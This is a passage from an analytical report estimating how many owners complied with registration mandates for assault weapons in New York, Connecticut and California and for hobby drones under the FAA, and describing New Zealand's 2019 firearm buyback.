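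The meaning of the figure also shifted as people repeated it. NRA-ILA's article said at least one million New York residents owned a covered gun, and The Trace reported as many as one million owners. *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (Smith, 2019), a report for the local news site Hudson Valley One, gave about one million guns, and The Post-Journal's editorial *Unenforceable Law Should Be Changed* gave up to one million guns. Item-level compliance was 4.4% if the figure counts guns, and owner-level compliance was 2.4% if it counts people, who at 1.9 guns each would have owned about 1.9 million.

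Leah Gunn Barrett, who ran a gun-control group in the state, replied in *Statement by New Yorkers Against Gun Violence on Assault Weapons Registrations* (2015) that nobody knew how many of these guns there were. She was right, but compliance would be low under any reasonable estimate. The 44,485 registered guns would be at least half of the total only if New Yorkers owned fewer than 90,000 covered guns. The lowest estimate for Connecticut in the next part of this section is 115,000, and New York has about three times as many people as Connecticut even without New York City.

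### Connecticut's count

Connecticut's law of April 2013 extended the state's ban to any semi-automatic firearm with a single military-style feature, such as a pistol grip. Guns made before the state's first ban were exempt unless that ban had named them. Owners could register a gun only if they had it lawfully before the new ban, and the form required a thumbprint and a notary's signature. Applications opened in July and closed on 31 December 2013. From the next day, having an unregistered assault weapon was a class D felony, whereas in New York it was a misdemeanour.

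The best-known account of the result in Connecticut is a Hartford Courant column, *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons* (Haar, 2014). The state police told Haar that they had received 47,916 applications by the end of 2013, plus 2,100 incomplete ones that owners might still correct. By early April 2014 the total was 50,242, according to BuzzFeed. NRA-ILA gave a lower count of 41,347 from the same police spokesman, perhaps tallied before officers had worked through the backlog.

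Owners also had to declare any magazine that held more than ten rounds. The police received 36,932 declarations by the deadline and sent another 1,277 back for more information. Each declaration came from one person and could list any number of magazines, and the police had not added them up. In 2011 the legislature's research office had reported more than two million such magazines in the state, based on NSSF information. Declaring all of them would have required an average of 54 per person. Most therefore probably went undeclared, although the two million was an industry estimate. Magazines have no serial numbers, so the police couldn't easily trace the undeclared ones.

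### Estimates of how many guns Connecticut's law covered

Haar used two estimates, both from the NSSF. The higher one started from the group's 2011 figure of 1.2 million rifles in Connecticut, derived from national sales and manufacturing data. Of these, 372,000 used high-capacity magazines. The NSSF's Jake McGuigan said the law covered most rifles of this kind, and 350,000 became the commonly used figure.

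The lower estimate came from the 460,000 background checks that Connecticut residents went through to buy rifles from retailers between November 1998 and October 2013. About 25% of the rifles sold in those years were AR-15s, so McGuigan calculated that the state might have 115,000 of them.

Haar also wrote that AR-15s made up 50% to 60% of American rifle sales. Applying that higher share to all 460,000 checks gives a total of 230,000 to 276,000, but the share is presumably too high for the earlier years, when the rifle was less popular.

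Sources also disagreed about what the 350,000 referred to. Haar's statement that compliance could be as low as 15% only works if it is the total number of covered guns. But *Connecticut*, in the conservative magazine The American Spectator, quoted a differently worded version of his column, in which up to 350,000 guns were *unregistered*, making the total about 400,000. NRA-ILA reported that 350,000 *residents* owned such guns. At the average of three or four guns per owner that Haar thought reasonable, the total would be between 1.05 and 1.4 million. That is roughly every rifle in the state on the NSSF's figures, so NRA-ILA's version is almost certainly a mistake.

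The table applies the other estimates to the April count of 50,242 applications.

| Basis for N | N | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle background checks, 25% AR-15s | 115,000 | 44% |
| Rifle background checks, 50% to 60% AR-15s | 230,000 to 276,000 | 18% to 22% |
| 350,000 as the total | 350,000 | 14% |
| 350,000 as the unregistered guns only | about 400,000 | 13% |

The estimate of 115,000 is probably too low. It leaves out covered guns other than AR-15s, private sales and guns bought before late 1998. It also applies an average share to the whole period, although rifle checks rose sharply at the end, when the AR-15 was most popular. Resales and guns that owners took out of the state inflate the estimate, but probably not by enough to offset these errors.

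The 350,000 estimate is probably too high, even though gun sales boomed after 2011. It is based on the assumption that Connecticut residents bought the same mix of rifles as other Americans, although the state had banned many models since 1993. It also seems to include older guns that were exempt. The most plausible total seems to be between 150,000 and 300,000, which would put compliance between about 17% and 33%.

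Some covered guns had also left the state or stopped being covered before the deadline. Haar listed owners who sold rifles to dealers or people elsewhere, destroyed them, gave them to the police or moved them to relatives and second homes in other states. He thought it highly unlikely that these accounted for most of the unregistered guns. But if there were 200,000 covered guns when the law passed and owners disposed of or altered 30,000, the compliance rate would rise from 25% to about 30%.

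The NSSF's figure of one million guns for New York may be too high for the same reasons. If it is reduced in the same proportion as Connecticut's 350,000, the estimate falls to between about 430,000 and 860,000 guns, and the compliance rate is 5% to 10%. The adjustment is crude, but New York's rate is still far below Connecticut's. New Yorkers registered fewer guns than Connecticut residents, although New York has more than five times as many people.

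### Civil disobedience and the other explanations

Paloma Capanna, the lawyer who sued for New York's figures on behalf of Bill Robinson, called the low count "a massive act of civil disobedience". She argued that gun owners had followed news of the SAFE Act too closely to be unaware of it. Tom King, president of the New York State Rifle & Pistol Association, guessed that most of those who had registered were police officers. If he was right, very few ordinary owners complied, but he offered no evidence.

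Some owners refused to register. Tony Guglielmo, a Republican state senator in Connecticut, told Haar about a constituent who said that most of his friends with military-style rifles had not registered them. The man compared the law to Prohibition and agreed when Guglielmo asked whether he meant civil disobedience. In New York, 52 of the 62 counties passed resolutions against the SAFE Act, so an owner there who did not register would have had plenty of local support.

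Capanna's argument, however, assumes that everyone missing from the register knew about the duty and kept the gun unaltered. In Connecticut, even opponents of the law doubted that owners knew. In The Day's *Gun owners try to beat registration deadline*, Wilson, a gun-rights leader whose organisation was challenging the law in court, said that too many people were unaware of the deadline or not paying attention. Boucher, a legislator, had asked the responsible agency in August to send notices to gun owners. In the Wilton Villager's *Gun registration deadline passes in state*, she said the agency had replied that it didn't have the resources.

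California's politicians had argued about the same question in 1991. Lungren blamed poor publicity by the state and local police. Senator Ruben Ayala, who had faced heavy NRA opposition at his last election, thought every gun owner in California knew about the law because the NRA had "the best network in the world". He may have been right about NRA members, but if nearly all owners had known and decided not to register, press reminders should not have produced a rush of applications.

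Owners can also know about a law and wrongly think they have already complied. Sean Brady, a lawyer for the NRA, predicted that many people would make this mistake in a later California registration, because they had filled in the government's forms when they bought their rifles (Los Angeles Times, *Assault weapon registrations in California are up 43% under new law*, 2018). The same mistake was easy to make in Connecticut, where dealers already reported each sale, including the gun's serial number, to the state police.

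Other owners who did not register may have broken the law knowingly, but more to protect themselves than to protest. Barrett pointed out that some people who had bought guns second-hand could not pass the background check that came with registration. If they had tried to register, they would have had to surrender the gun and explain where they got it.

Owners may also have altered their guns instead of registering them, which is easy when the law defines assault weapons by their features. One Connecticut owner told NRA-ILA that he had just tested a shotgun fitted with a straight stock in place of its pistol grip. In New York, manufacturers redesigned the AR-15 to remove the banned features. The manager of Just Right Carbines in Rochester said that he had shown altered guns to judges, sheriffs and state troopers, and that all of them thought the guns would be legal. Most of this evidence is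 about new guns on sale, and nobody knows how many existing owners changed theirs.

Overestimating the number of covered guns also inflates the estimated number of owners who refused to register. If Connecticut had 350,000 covered guns, about 300,000 went unregistered. If it had 115,000, about 65,000 did. At three or four guns per owner, the first figure implies roughly 85,000 noncompliant owners and the second roughly 20,000. New York's registrants averaged only 1.9 guns, and if Connecticut's noncompliant owners were similar, both estimates of owners would be nearly twice as high.

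Deliberate refusal is a better explanation for the shortfall in registrations in New York than in Connecticut. New York's count is so low that ignorance of the law and altering guns to avoid registration would have to be implausibly common to explain most of the shortfall. In Connecticut, refusal, missed deadlines, altered guns and an overestimate of how many guns were covered could together explain the shortfall, and the counts don't show how much each contributed.

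### Enforcement

Mike Lawlor, the governor's undersecretary for criminal justice, told Cohen in *New Law Stubs Toe On A Tough Unknown*, a public radio report, that Connecticut's officials did not plan to look for violators. He said otherwise law-abiding people probably wouldn't get a felony conviction the first time. He also said the goal was "to have fewer of these weapons in circulation", not to have a complete registry, and that the ban on sales would achieve this over time.

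Lawlor said this after the low count had become embarrassing, so it may partly be an excuse, but it fits how the law works. An owner can't legally sell an unregistered rifle in the state or take it to a shooting range, so the law restricts the gun's use even if the police never find it. Joel Cramer, a gun dealer who thought the law pointless, told Cohen that he registered because he would otherwise have "a $600 toy sitting in the closet doing nothing". Owners who only wanted to keep a rifle at home had less reason to register.

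The state had some third-party records that could help identify people who had failed to register, although Cohen reported that officials had no way to do so. Haar suggested comparing the list of people who had passed background checks for military-style rifles with the list of registrants, and dealers' sales reports gave the make and model of each gun. These records would have given the police a list of people to write to, though they would have missed many private sales and couldn't show who had since sold or altered a rifle. Lawlor said that the firearms unit might consider sending letters but ruled out an aggressive hunt.

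In February 2014 Connecticut agreed to accept late registration forms that owners had signed and had notarised by 1 January and posted by 4 January. *Connecticut Will Accept Some Late Assault Weapons Registration Applications* (Connecticut Public, 2014) reports that the state expected this to cover 160 weapons and 398 magazine declarations. Other late applicants got a letter with four choices: disable the gun, sell it to a dealer, take it out of the state or hand it over. The police firearms unit told an NRA lobbyist that it had not sent the letter, but a police spokesman then confirmed that it was real. As in California, late applicants had identified themselves to the state, while owners who never applied heard nothing.

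Smith reported only 11 arrests in New York for failing to register since the SAFE Act took effect, along with 62 for possessing a large-capacity magazine. In Ulster County, north of New York City, owners had registered 463 guns and police had arrested nobody for failing to register. The county's sheriff, Paul VanBlarcum, publicly criticized the law. He told his deputies to use their discretion and said they were not actively looking to enforce any part of it.

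PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, obtained state data showing 11,893 arrests for SAFE Act violations up to February 2017. This total covers every offence under the Act, which also regulated private gun sales, and only a tiny part of it was for registration offences. About 81% of the arrests were in New York City, which had one for every 692 people, compared with one for every 3,411 adults upstate. Upstate arrests were also mostly in cities, with Buffalo accounting for 78% of Erie County's and Rochester for 81% of Monroe County's.

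Tioga and Lewis counties had no arrests under the Act, and Wyoming County had one. Two upstate sheriffs told PolitiFact they saw few violations, and one said residents followed the rules. They may be right about illegal sales, but their accounts are hard to reconcile with the statewide registration count. The arrests seem to reflect ordinary policing of illegal guns in cities, while unregistered rifles are probably more common in rural counties.

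Police in the earlier states had acted similarly. In California, police and sheriffs' officials told the Los Angeles Times that they would deal with unregistered guns only if they found them through other offences or complaints. New Jersey made this a formal policy by requiring officers to consult the county prosecutor before starting an investigation that was only about an assault weapon. Del Tufo's office reviewed 143 assault-weapon cases and found only three in which police had been investigating weapons offences alone. He presented this as proof that the law did not target otherwise law-abiding people. It also meant that an owner who kept an unregistered rifle at home and stayed out of trouble ran very little risk.

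### Later registration periods

Connecticut's first count was clearly incomplete, even without a new estimate, and some politicians called for another registration period in 2014. Haar thought the legislature should allow one and run an outreach campaign with it. Others told Cohen that lawmakers were unlikely to reopen such a divisive subject in an election year.

Connecticut opened another registration in 2023 for two groups of guns that the earlier bans had not covered, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Commemorates 30th Anniversary of Assault Weapons Ban* (2023). The first was guns made before 13 September 1994. The second was "other" firearms, which have banned features but do not legally count as rifles, pistols or shotguns. Owners had until 1 May 2024 to apply.

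The Day's *Assault weapon deadline looming* described a rush of customers to a gun shop as the deadline approached. Some of their guns might already have been in the state's records, but owners still needed the new certificate. An owner who relied on the earlier paperwork could therefore have broken the law by mistake, as Brady had feared would happen in California.

California has repeatedly widened its definition of an assault weapon. By 2018 owners had registered 157,540 guns under its earlier laws, but that total covers several definitions and more than one registration period, so it can't be compared with the 1990 estimate of 300,000. A 2016 law added rifles with a "bullet button", a magazine release that the shooter presses with a tool. Manufacturers had used it to get around the older ban. By July 2018 the state had received applications to register 68,848 more guns, most of them still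 pending at the end of June. The Firearms Policy Coalition estimated compliance at about 3%.

Technical problems probably reduced the number of applications. The original deadline was 1 January 2018, but the legislature moved it to the end of June after the state's Department of Justice asked for more time to open an online system. The system went online in August 2017. Firearms Policy Coalition's *FPC Releases New Data on CA DOJ Bullet-Button Assault Weapon Registration Debacle* (2018) claimed that it crashed for many owners in the last week before the deadline. The state said that its website had worked correctly.

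Gun-rights groups sued, and a federal judge's order in 2021 led California to reopen registration from 13 January to 12 April 2022 (California Department of Justice, 2021). Some owners who missed the 2018 deadline had therefore tried to register, but a compliance rate calculated that summer would have counted them with those who refused.

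## Drone registration in the United States since 2015

In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, told hobbyists to register the drones they were already flying. Registration took about five minutes online and cost $5. Unlike the gun mandates, it came with no ban or background check. By March 2020 the register held more than 1.5 million entries. The FAA never measured how many people had failed to register, and the main estimate of non-compliance, 5% to 12%, depends on several weak assumptions.

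### The rule of December 2015

Federal law already required people to register an aircraft before flying it, but the FAA had chosen not to apply this to model aircraft. It changed its position in October 2015. It expected Americans to buy 1.6 million hobby drones that year, half of them in the last three months, and thought many of the buyers would know nothing about airspace rules. According to the FAA's economic analysis, *Interim Final Rule Regulatory Evaluation* (Morris and Thurston, 2015), the existing paper process took an applicant about half an hour and cost the agency $22 per aircraft. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) created an online alternative. The agency issued it on 16 December as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented on it.

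The rule covers drones flown outdoors that weigh more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds. Hobbyists give their name, address and email and receive one number, which they put on every drone they own. Commercial users register each drone separately for $5 and give its make, model and, where available, serial number. Owners must renew every three years for another $5.

Hobbyists who had flown their drone before 21 December 2015 had until 19 February 2016 to register. Anyone who acquired a drone later had to register before its first outdoor flight. Only the first group faced a retroactive mandate. Owners who never flew their drones did not have to register, so surveys of drone ownership overstate the number of people required to register.

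Giving each hobbyist a single number also made the register easier to maintain. Morris and Thurston assumed that only 10% of hobby drones survived into a second year, so most entries in a list of individual drones would have been out of date within a year. Under the FAA's rule, a hobbyist who crashed one drone and bought another had nothing to report. But the register doesn't show how many drones a hobbyist has, or which models.

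The maximum penalties were severe for a product that many people bought as a toy. An owner who failed to register could face a civil penalty of up to $27,500, or a criminal fine of up to $250,000 and three years in prison, according to Vanian's *Failure To Register Your Drone Today Could Lead To Tough Penalties* (2016), published on deadline day. The FAA refunded the fee to people who registered in the first 30 days, according to The Hill's *Drone users face jail time, fines if they don’t register*.

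### Registrations by the deadline

In early February 2016 the FAA's head, Michael Huerta, announced that more than 325,000 drone owners had registered, exceeding the 320,000 registered manned aircraft, according to Insurance Journal. This comparison does not show what share of drone owners had registered. AJC's *Drone registration deadline is near* (2016) put the count at more than 342,000 on 18 February, the day before the deadline.

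The FAA's own forecast is a possible denominator for the compliance rate. Morris and Thurston expected 979,000 hobbyists to register in the first period if everyone complied. They forecast 1.4 million hobby drones above the weight limit and assumed that a fifth of all hobby drones were lighter, which implies about 1.75 million in total. They also assumed that 80% of hobbyists had one drone, 15% had three and 5% had five, an average of 1.5 each. This gives about 1.17 million hobbyists, or 979,000 after removing the 16% whom they expected to own only light drones.

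On that basis, 35% of hobbyists had registered by the day before the deadline. The forecast relied on sales estimates from interviews with manufacturers and retailers, and the FAA admitted that these estimates were very uncertain. The true rate was probably higher, because some people who received a drone for Christmas had presumably not flown it outdoors by February. There may also have been a late rush, because the Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyists' association, had asked its members to wait until the last moment while it negotiated for a different programme, according to DroneLife.

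These figures don't separate existing owners, to whom the mandate applied retroactively, from new ones. The 979,000 includes people who bought drones in the last quarter of 2015, many of whom would have first flown them after 21 December and so counted as new owners. The 342,000 registrants also include both groups. Nobody appears to have published a count of people who registered drones they were already flying, so the compliance rate for existing owners is unknown.

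After a year the FAA called the programme an "unqualified success" and reported more than 616,000 registrations. McNabb (2016), in *First Anniversary of Drone Registration*, was more doubtful. Nobody knew how many drones Americans owned, but industry analysts thought that more than a million had been sold in the previous holiday season, and many owners seemed unaware of the programme. The FAA's total also counted each hobbyist once but commercial drones individually. Even if all 616,000 registrations had been hobbyists, they would have been 49% of the 1.25 million hobbyists that Morris and Thurston had forecast by the end of 2016.

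### The 2017 court ruling

A hobbyist filed the first legal challenge, *Taylor v FAA* (2015), on 24 December, three days after the rule took effect. The petition relied on a 2012 law in which Congress said the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The FAA argued that the rule created no new duty, because Congress had long required the registration of all aircraft and the agency was merely offering an easier way to comply.

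On 19 May 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the hobbyist and struck down the registration rule as it applied to model aircraft. Commercial users still had to register, but hobbyists did not for almost seven months. Congress restored their duty that December in the annual defence bill, which settled the legal question, according to the FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021).

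The register listed 936,957 hobbyists by 31 May 2018, according to the FAA, at least 320,000 more than in December 2016. It grew by an average of about 19,000 a month over that period, compared with about 51,000 a month for all registrations in the programme's first year, which included the rush before the deadline. The counts don't show how many of the new registrants signed up voluntarily while the rule was suspended and how many waited until Congress restored it.

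| Date | Hobbyists registered | Commercial and other drones registered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2016 | over 342,000 | not yet in the online system | over 342,000 |
| December 2016 | not separated | not separated | over 616,000 |
| 31 May 2018 | 936,957 | 218,033 | 1,154,990 |
| 10 March 2020 | 1,117,900 | 441,709 | 1,559,609 |
| November 2025 | 371,334 | 466,179 | 837,513 |

The November 2025 figure for commercial and other drones includes 12,544 that owners registered on paper. Every total in the table from 2018 onwards combines a count of people with a count of aircraft.

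### The Academy's estimate of non-compliance

In 2018 Congress ordered an independent assessment of the programme. The National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit body that advises governments, delivered it in May 2020, and the FAA later sent it to Congress with its own response. The Academy found that no FAA office had the job of tracking compliance and that the agency could not supply a rate. It therefore constructed one from an estimate by the FAA's forecasters, in four steps:

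- It started from about 1.1 million hobby registrations and 400,000 commercial ones.
- The forecasters thought that hobbyists owned 40% more drones than there were hobby registrations. That makes 1.54 million hobby drones, or 440,000 more than the number of registrations.
- The FAA attributed half of this gap, 220,000 drones, to registered hobbyists who lawfully flew several drones under one number. It attributed between 25% and 50% of the gap, or 110,000 to 220,000 drones, to non-compliance.
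- Adding the 440,000 to the 1.5 million registrations gives 1.94 million. The Academy reported that the unregistered drones made up between 5% and 12% of this total.

The last step adds people to drones, because the 1.1 million hobby registrations count people, while the 400,000 commercial registrations and the 440,000 count drones. Dividing unregistered hobby drones by all hobby drones gives a consistent non-compliance rate of 7% to 14%, so 86% to 93% of hobby drones had a registered owner. The Academy makes a similar error in its own conclusions, where it describes the 110,000 to 220,000 drones as that many "recreational users".

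The third step has a larger problem, because the FAA did not explain how it arrived at the shares. At the lower figure for non-compliance, shares of 50% and 25% leave a quarter of the gap unexplained. The split also implies that registered hobbyists owned an average of 1.2 drones, whereas the FAA's economists had assumed 1.5 in 2015. At that average, registered hobbyists alone would have owned 1.65 million drones, which is more than the forecasters thought all hobbyists owned, so there would have been no unregistered drones. The estimate of non-compliance therefore depends largely on the assumed number of drones per person.

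The estimate of 1.54 million is also uncertain. The forecasters used reports on household ownership from a consumer technology trade group, a market research firm and the Academy of Model Aeronautics, which had surveyed its own members. Members of a hobby association probably own more aircraft than a typical drone owner. The reports did not separate drones by the FAA's weight limits, so they may have included some that owners did not have to register. Manufacturers kept their sales figures confidential, so the forecasters could not check the estimate against them. While the Academy was finishing its report, the FAA lowered its estimate of the difference from 40% to 34%. On the same assumptions, that reduces the number of unregistered drones to between about 94,000 and 187,000.

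For commercial drones, the FAA assumed that everyone had registered. The Academy was right that this was only an assumption, but its evidence against it was poor. It compared the roughly 400,000 commercial drones on the register in February 2020 with an FAA estimate that more than 600,000 were sold in 2016 alone. That estimate was a forecast, which the FAA had made in 2015 assuming a "largely unconstrained operating environment". The same forecast led Morris and Thurston to expect 8.3 million commercial registrations between 2016 and 2019. Dividing 400,000 by that number would give a compliance rate of 5%. It is much more likely that the forecast was far too high than that 19 in 20 commercial drones were unregistered.

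The register may also include people who no longer own a drone, since hobbyists who gave up flying had little reason to remove themselves. Morris and Thurston assumed that none would, and expected a fifth of hobbyists to quit each year. If a quarter of the 1.1 million registered hobbyists no longer had a drone in 2020, the remaining 825,000, with 1.2 drones each, would have owned 990,000 of the 1.54 million hobby drones. Compliance would then have been 64%.

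| Assumptions about hobbyists in early 2020 | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Academy's figures, counting only hobby drones | 86% to 93% |
| As above, but registered hobbyists own 1.5 drones each | above 100%, which is impossible |
| As in the first row, but a quarter of registrants have quit | 64% |
| Registrations compared with the FAA's 2015 forecast of 2.7 million hobby registrations by the end of 2019 | 41% |

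The 41% is probably too low, because the 2015 sales forecasts seem to have been too high for hobby drones as well as commercial ones. The 93% is probably too high, because it counts everyone on the register as an active flyer. A compliance rate between 50% and 90% seems most plausible, but nobody has the data to narrow that range.

GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, cites an FAA estimate of about 1.5 million small drones in the country in 2018. This estimate probably isn't independent support for the Academy's numbers, because adding 40% to the 936,957 hobbyists registered in May 2018 and then adding the 218,033 commercial drones also gives about 1.5 million. If the FAA calculated its estimate this way, the denominator of the compliance rate was mostly the number of registrations multiplied by a constant, so it would have risen and fallen with registrations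 regardless of how many owners complied.

Better figures were slow to appear because the FAA treated registration counts as a measure of compliance. Congress had asked it to develop measures of compliance, and the FAA replied in 2021 that it tracked registrations weekly and that each one was an act of compliance. That is true, but the count leaves out owners who did not register.

### Notice at the point of sale

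The simplest explanation for most of the missing registrations is that owners did not know about the rule. The Academy found that online marketplaces often did not mention registration, and that some of those that did linked to unofficial websites instead of the FAA. Very few manufacturers included a notice on or in the box. Some explained that they sold the same package in countries with different rules. McNabb had written in 2016 that new drones from major manufacturers came with registration information, so either manufacturers had become less likely to include it or the major brands included it more often than the rest of the market.

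The FAA had considered requiring retailers to register drones when they sold them. Manufacturers and retailers thought this too onerous, and the manufacturers promised to support registration in other ways. A 2016 law then required manufacturers to supply a safety statement with each drone. The FAA wrote a suitable statement and put it on its website but had not enforced the requirement by 2020.

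Many hobbyists also thought of a drone as a toy and had never dealt with an aviation regulator. The FAA's publicity did little to reach them at first. The Academy counted only 15 posts about registration on the agency's Twitter account between January 2019 and its report, including replies and reposts, and it found the registration website hard to navigate. The $5 fee does not seem to have deterred people, since nobody the Academy interviewed thought it did.

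### Enforcement

Owners who did know about the rule had little reason to fear the $27,500 penalty. Between October 2014 and December 2019, the FAA conducted 740 drone investigations, which led to 609 counselling sessions, and imposed 67 civil penalties for drone violations of all kinds. The FAA says it generally counsels people it finds flying an unregistered drone and seeks fines mainly in high-profile cases, such as when a drone interferes with manned aircraft or flies near a large crowd.

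The FAA recorded 2,428 drone events in 2018, many of them unconfirmed sightings, and obtained information about the operator in only 77 (3%). The registration number is on the drone itself, so it can help identify a drone that has crashed or that police have seized, but not one in flight. The agency originally let owners put the number inside the battery compartment, but in 2019 it required them to put it on the outside because police worried that someone could hide a bomb in the compartment.

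Local police were the FAA's best source of information, but they could not search the register directly. They had to telephone one of 13 FAA agents, who also worked on other matters such as drug smuggling. Nine of the 11 law enforcement stakeholders GAO interviewed said that officers might not know how to respond to a drone incident or what to tell the FAA. GAO chose its interviewees to cover a range of places, so the interviews are not a national survey, but they are consistent with what police told the Academy.

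Poor notice probably reduced registration more than weak enforcement did. Penalties can't deter someone who has never heard of the rule, and a hobbyist who has heard of it can register in five minutes. But the Academy did not survey people who had failed to register, so the relative importance of ignorance, laziness and refusal is a guess.

### The software lock

The Academy recommended that the FAA explore requiring manufacturers to use software that keeps a drone from flying until its owner indicates that they have registered and have passed the knowledge test that Congress now requires of hobbyists. Some manufacturers could already do this through their flight apps, but few did.

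A lock like this would have worked mainly as a reminder. As the Academy described it, owners would only have to indicate that they had registered, and anyone could do so falsely. The lock would still reach owners who did not know about the rule, at the moment when they most wanted to comply. To stop deliberate evasion, the drone or its app would have to check the owner's registration number against the FAA's register, which would require a connection between the manufacturer's systems and the government's. Drones that people already owned would also need a software update, which an owner who wanted to avoid registering could decline to install.

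The FAA rejected the recommendation in July 2021. It said it could not require locks without a new regulation and had not decided whether to write one, but that manufacturers could add locks voluntarily. The need for a new regulation was a weak objection, because any requirement would have involved one and the Academy had only asked the agency to explore a requirement. The FAA did not discuss whether locks would work or what they would cost.

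### Expired registrations and the fall after 2020

Drone registrations fell from 1,559,609 in March 2020 to 837,513 in November 2025, according to the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025). The whole decline was in hobbyist registrations, which fell by two thirds, from 1,117,900 to 371,334, while commercial registrations rose slightly. The FAA's page does not explain the decline.

The number probably fell in part because the FAA changed what it counted. In July 2021 the agency wrote that more than two million owners "have registered as of January 2021", which fits a running total of everyone who had ever registered, including people whose three-year registrations had expired. If the 2025 figure covers only current registrations, much of the fall happened when the FAA removed old entries, and the earlier totals overstated how many registered people were still flying.

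Many registrations would have expired even if everyone had obeyed the rule. Morris and Thurston forecast that, with full compliance, 979,000 hobbyists would register in the first period but only 501,000 would renew three years later. They assumed that 20% would quit flying each year, which leaves 51% after three years. A low renewal rate is therefore weak evidence that owners were breaking the law.

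However, quitting alone is unlikely to explain the fall. If a fifth of the hobbyists registered in March 2020 had left each year, about 315,000 would have remained in November 2025. The actual number was only 56,000 higher, so there would have been hardly any new hobbyists in more than five years. Yet the FAA's page reports 1,226,168 certificates, more than three for each registered hobbyist, for the hobbyists' knowledge test, a requirement that Congress introduced in 2018.

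The ratio does not measure compliance, because Congress requires the test of everyone who flies for fun, including people whose drones are too light to need registration and people who fly someone else's drone. The number of certificates is also a running total, so it includes people who have since quit. Even so, the gap of about 855,000 between test-takers and registered hobbyists makes it unlikely that the hobby has had few newcomers. Many newcomers probably own light drones, have not registered, or registered once and never renewed.

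Hobbyists can lawfully avoid registration by flying drones below the 0.55-pound limit. The FAA recognised in 2015 that the limit might encourage manufacturers to produce more of these drones but, given the technology available, expected no large shift by 2020. If hobbyists have since replaced heavier drones with lighter ones, registrations would fall without anyone breaking the law. Distinguishing this from failure to renew would require sales figures by weight.

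Fleet forecasts do not establish the compliance rate either. GAO reported that the FAA expected up to three million small drones in the country by 2023. At 1.5 drones per hobbyist, the November 2025 register covers about a million drones, a third of that number. But three million was the top of the forecast range, and the FAA's earlier forecasts had been much too high.

### Remote identification

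The FAA responded to most of these problems with remote identification, which makes a drone broadcast its identity and location in flight. It proposed the rule in December 2019 and published the final version in January 2021. The proposal would also have made hobbyists register the serial number of each drone, instead of using one registration number for all their drones.

Remote identification could make it possible to estimate a compliance rate without knowing how many drones exist. Someone could place receivers at a sample of locations, record the drones that flew past and check how many were on the register. The calculation is the same as for police encounters with guns, but the sample would not consist mostly of people suspected of crimes. The register would need to contain serial numbers for hobby drones, because otherwise a drone whose owner had complied might not match any entry.

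Receivers can't detect a drone that doesn't broadcast, and an owner who ignores one FAA rule is probably more likely to ignore another, so the measured registration rate would be too high. People who fly often would also appear in the sample more often than people who fly twice a year. Pairing the receivers with radar or human observers would show how many drones weren't broadcasting, but not whether their owners had registered.

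When the Academy asked the FAA to publish compliance trends regularly, the FAA replied in 2021 that tracking them before remote identification was in place would be counterproductive, and that it would decide how to report them afterwards. Its November 2025 page lists the number of registrations, certified pilots and test certificates, but no compliance rate.

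## New Zealand's 2019 buyback and the firearms register that followed

In 2019 New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns and paid owners to hand them in. By February 2020 owners had surrendered or modified 61,332 guns, which could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly all of those the ban covered. The country then started registering the guns that were still legal. By the end of August 2026 the new register held 715,982 firearms, or 45% of the official estimate of the total, with two years left before the final deadline.

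### Why the police had no list

New Zealand had already kept a firearms register and abandoned it. The Arms Act 1958 required people to have a permit for their guns, and the police kept the records on paper. In 1973, 66% of the entries were inaccurate in some respect, according to a timeline in *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), a report by the Office of the Auditor-General, New Zealand's public-spending watchdog. The errors could be anything from an old address to the wrong gun, so many of the entries may still have been useful. Officials nevertheless decided that a paper register cost more than it was worth.

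The Arms Act 1983 moved the checks from the gun to the owner. People judged "fit and proper" got a licence and could then own any number of ordinary rifles and shotguns without telling the police what they had. Only pistols and restricted weapons still had to be registered.

Parliament tightened the rules after a mass shooting at Aramoana in 1990. From 1992 licences lasted ten years instead of a lifetime, and owners of military-style semi-automatics needed a special permission on their licence, called an E endorsement. The police recorded the guns that people held under it. But the category was narrow, and owners could easily move a gun in or out of it. A semi-automatic rifle with a small magazine needed only an ordinary licence, and its owner could turn it into a military-style one by attaching a larger magazine, which anyone could buy. In 1997 an official review by T. M. Thorp recommended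 that the state ban military-style semi-automatics and buy them back, but Parliament did not ban them until 2019.

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. The police then knew the name of every licence holder in the country, but had records of only about 15,000 of the guns that Parliament was about to ban.

### A paid surrender

Parliament passed the ban almost unanimously on 11 April 2019. It covered most semi-automatic firearms, along with large magazines and certain parts. Owners could hand these in under an amnesty between 20 June and 20 December 2019, and the government paid those with a valid firearms licence.

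The police took advice from Australia, which had run a buyback after the 1996 mass shooting at Port Arthur, and two Australians helped develop the New Zealand scheme. Following Australia's lessons, New Zealand advertised nationally, covered magazines as well as guns, and let people without a licence surrender guns without prosecution or payment. By 21 December, about 9% of the firearms collected had come in under this unpaid amnesty.

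Although the buyback was not a registration, it is useful evidence because, like the mandates in Canada and New York, it depended on owners coming forward with guns that mostly appeared on no list. Payment should have made compliance higher than under a plain registration law, and losing the gun should have made it lower, so the result can't be carried over directly to registration. (Canada has since combined the two, in a scheme that pays owners who first declare their banned guns.)

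The police paid 95% of a base price for a gun in new or near-new condition, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition. According to *Part 3* of the Office of the Auditor-General's report on the scheme, 58% of the guns handed in were new or near new and 2% were in poor condition. If the other 40% were used, owners received about 84% of the base price on average. Owners could pay NZ$138 to have an expert panel value a gun that was rare or worth at least 30% more than its listed price. The police expected compensation to total about NZ$120 million, a little under NZ$2,000 for each gun, although some of the money went on magazines and parts. Running the scheme was likely to cost up to another NZ$35 million, nearly double its budget.

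Handing in a gun was fairly easy. The police held 605 collection events in community halls and stadiums, as far away as the Chatham Islands, and 43 gun shops also accepted them. At the events, an assessor graded each gun, and a machine then bent it in three places.

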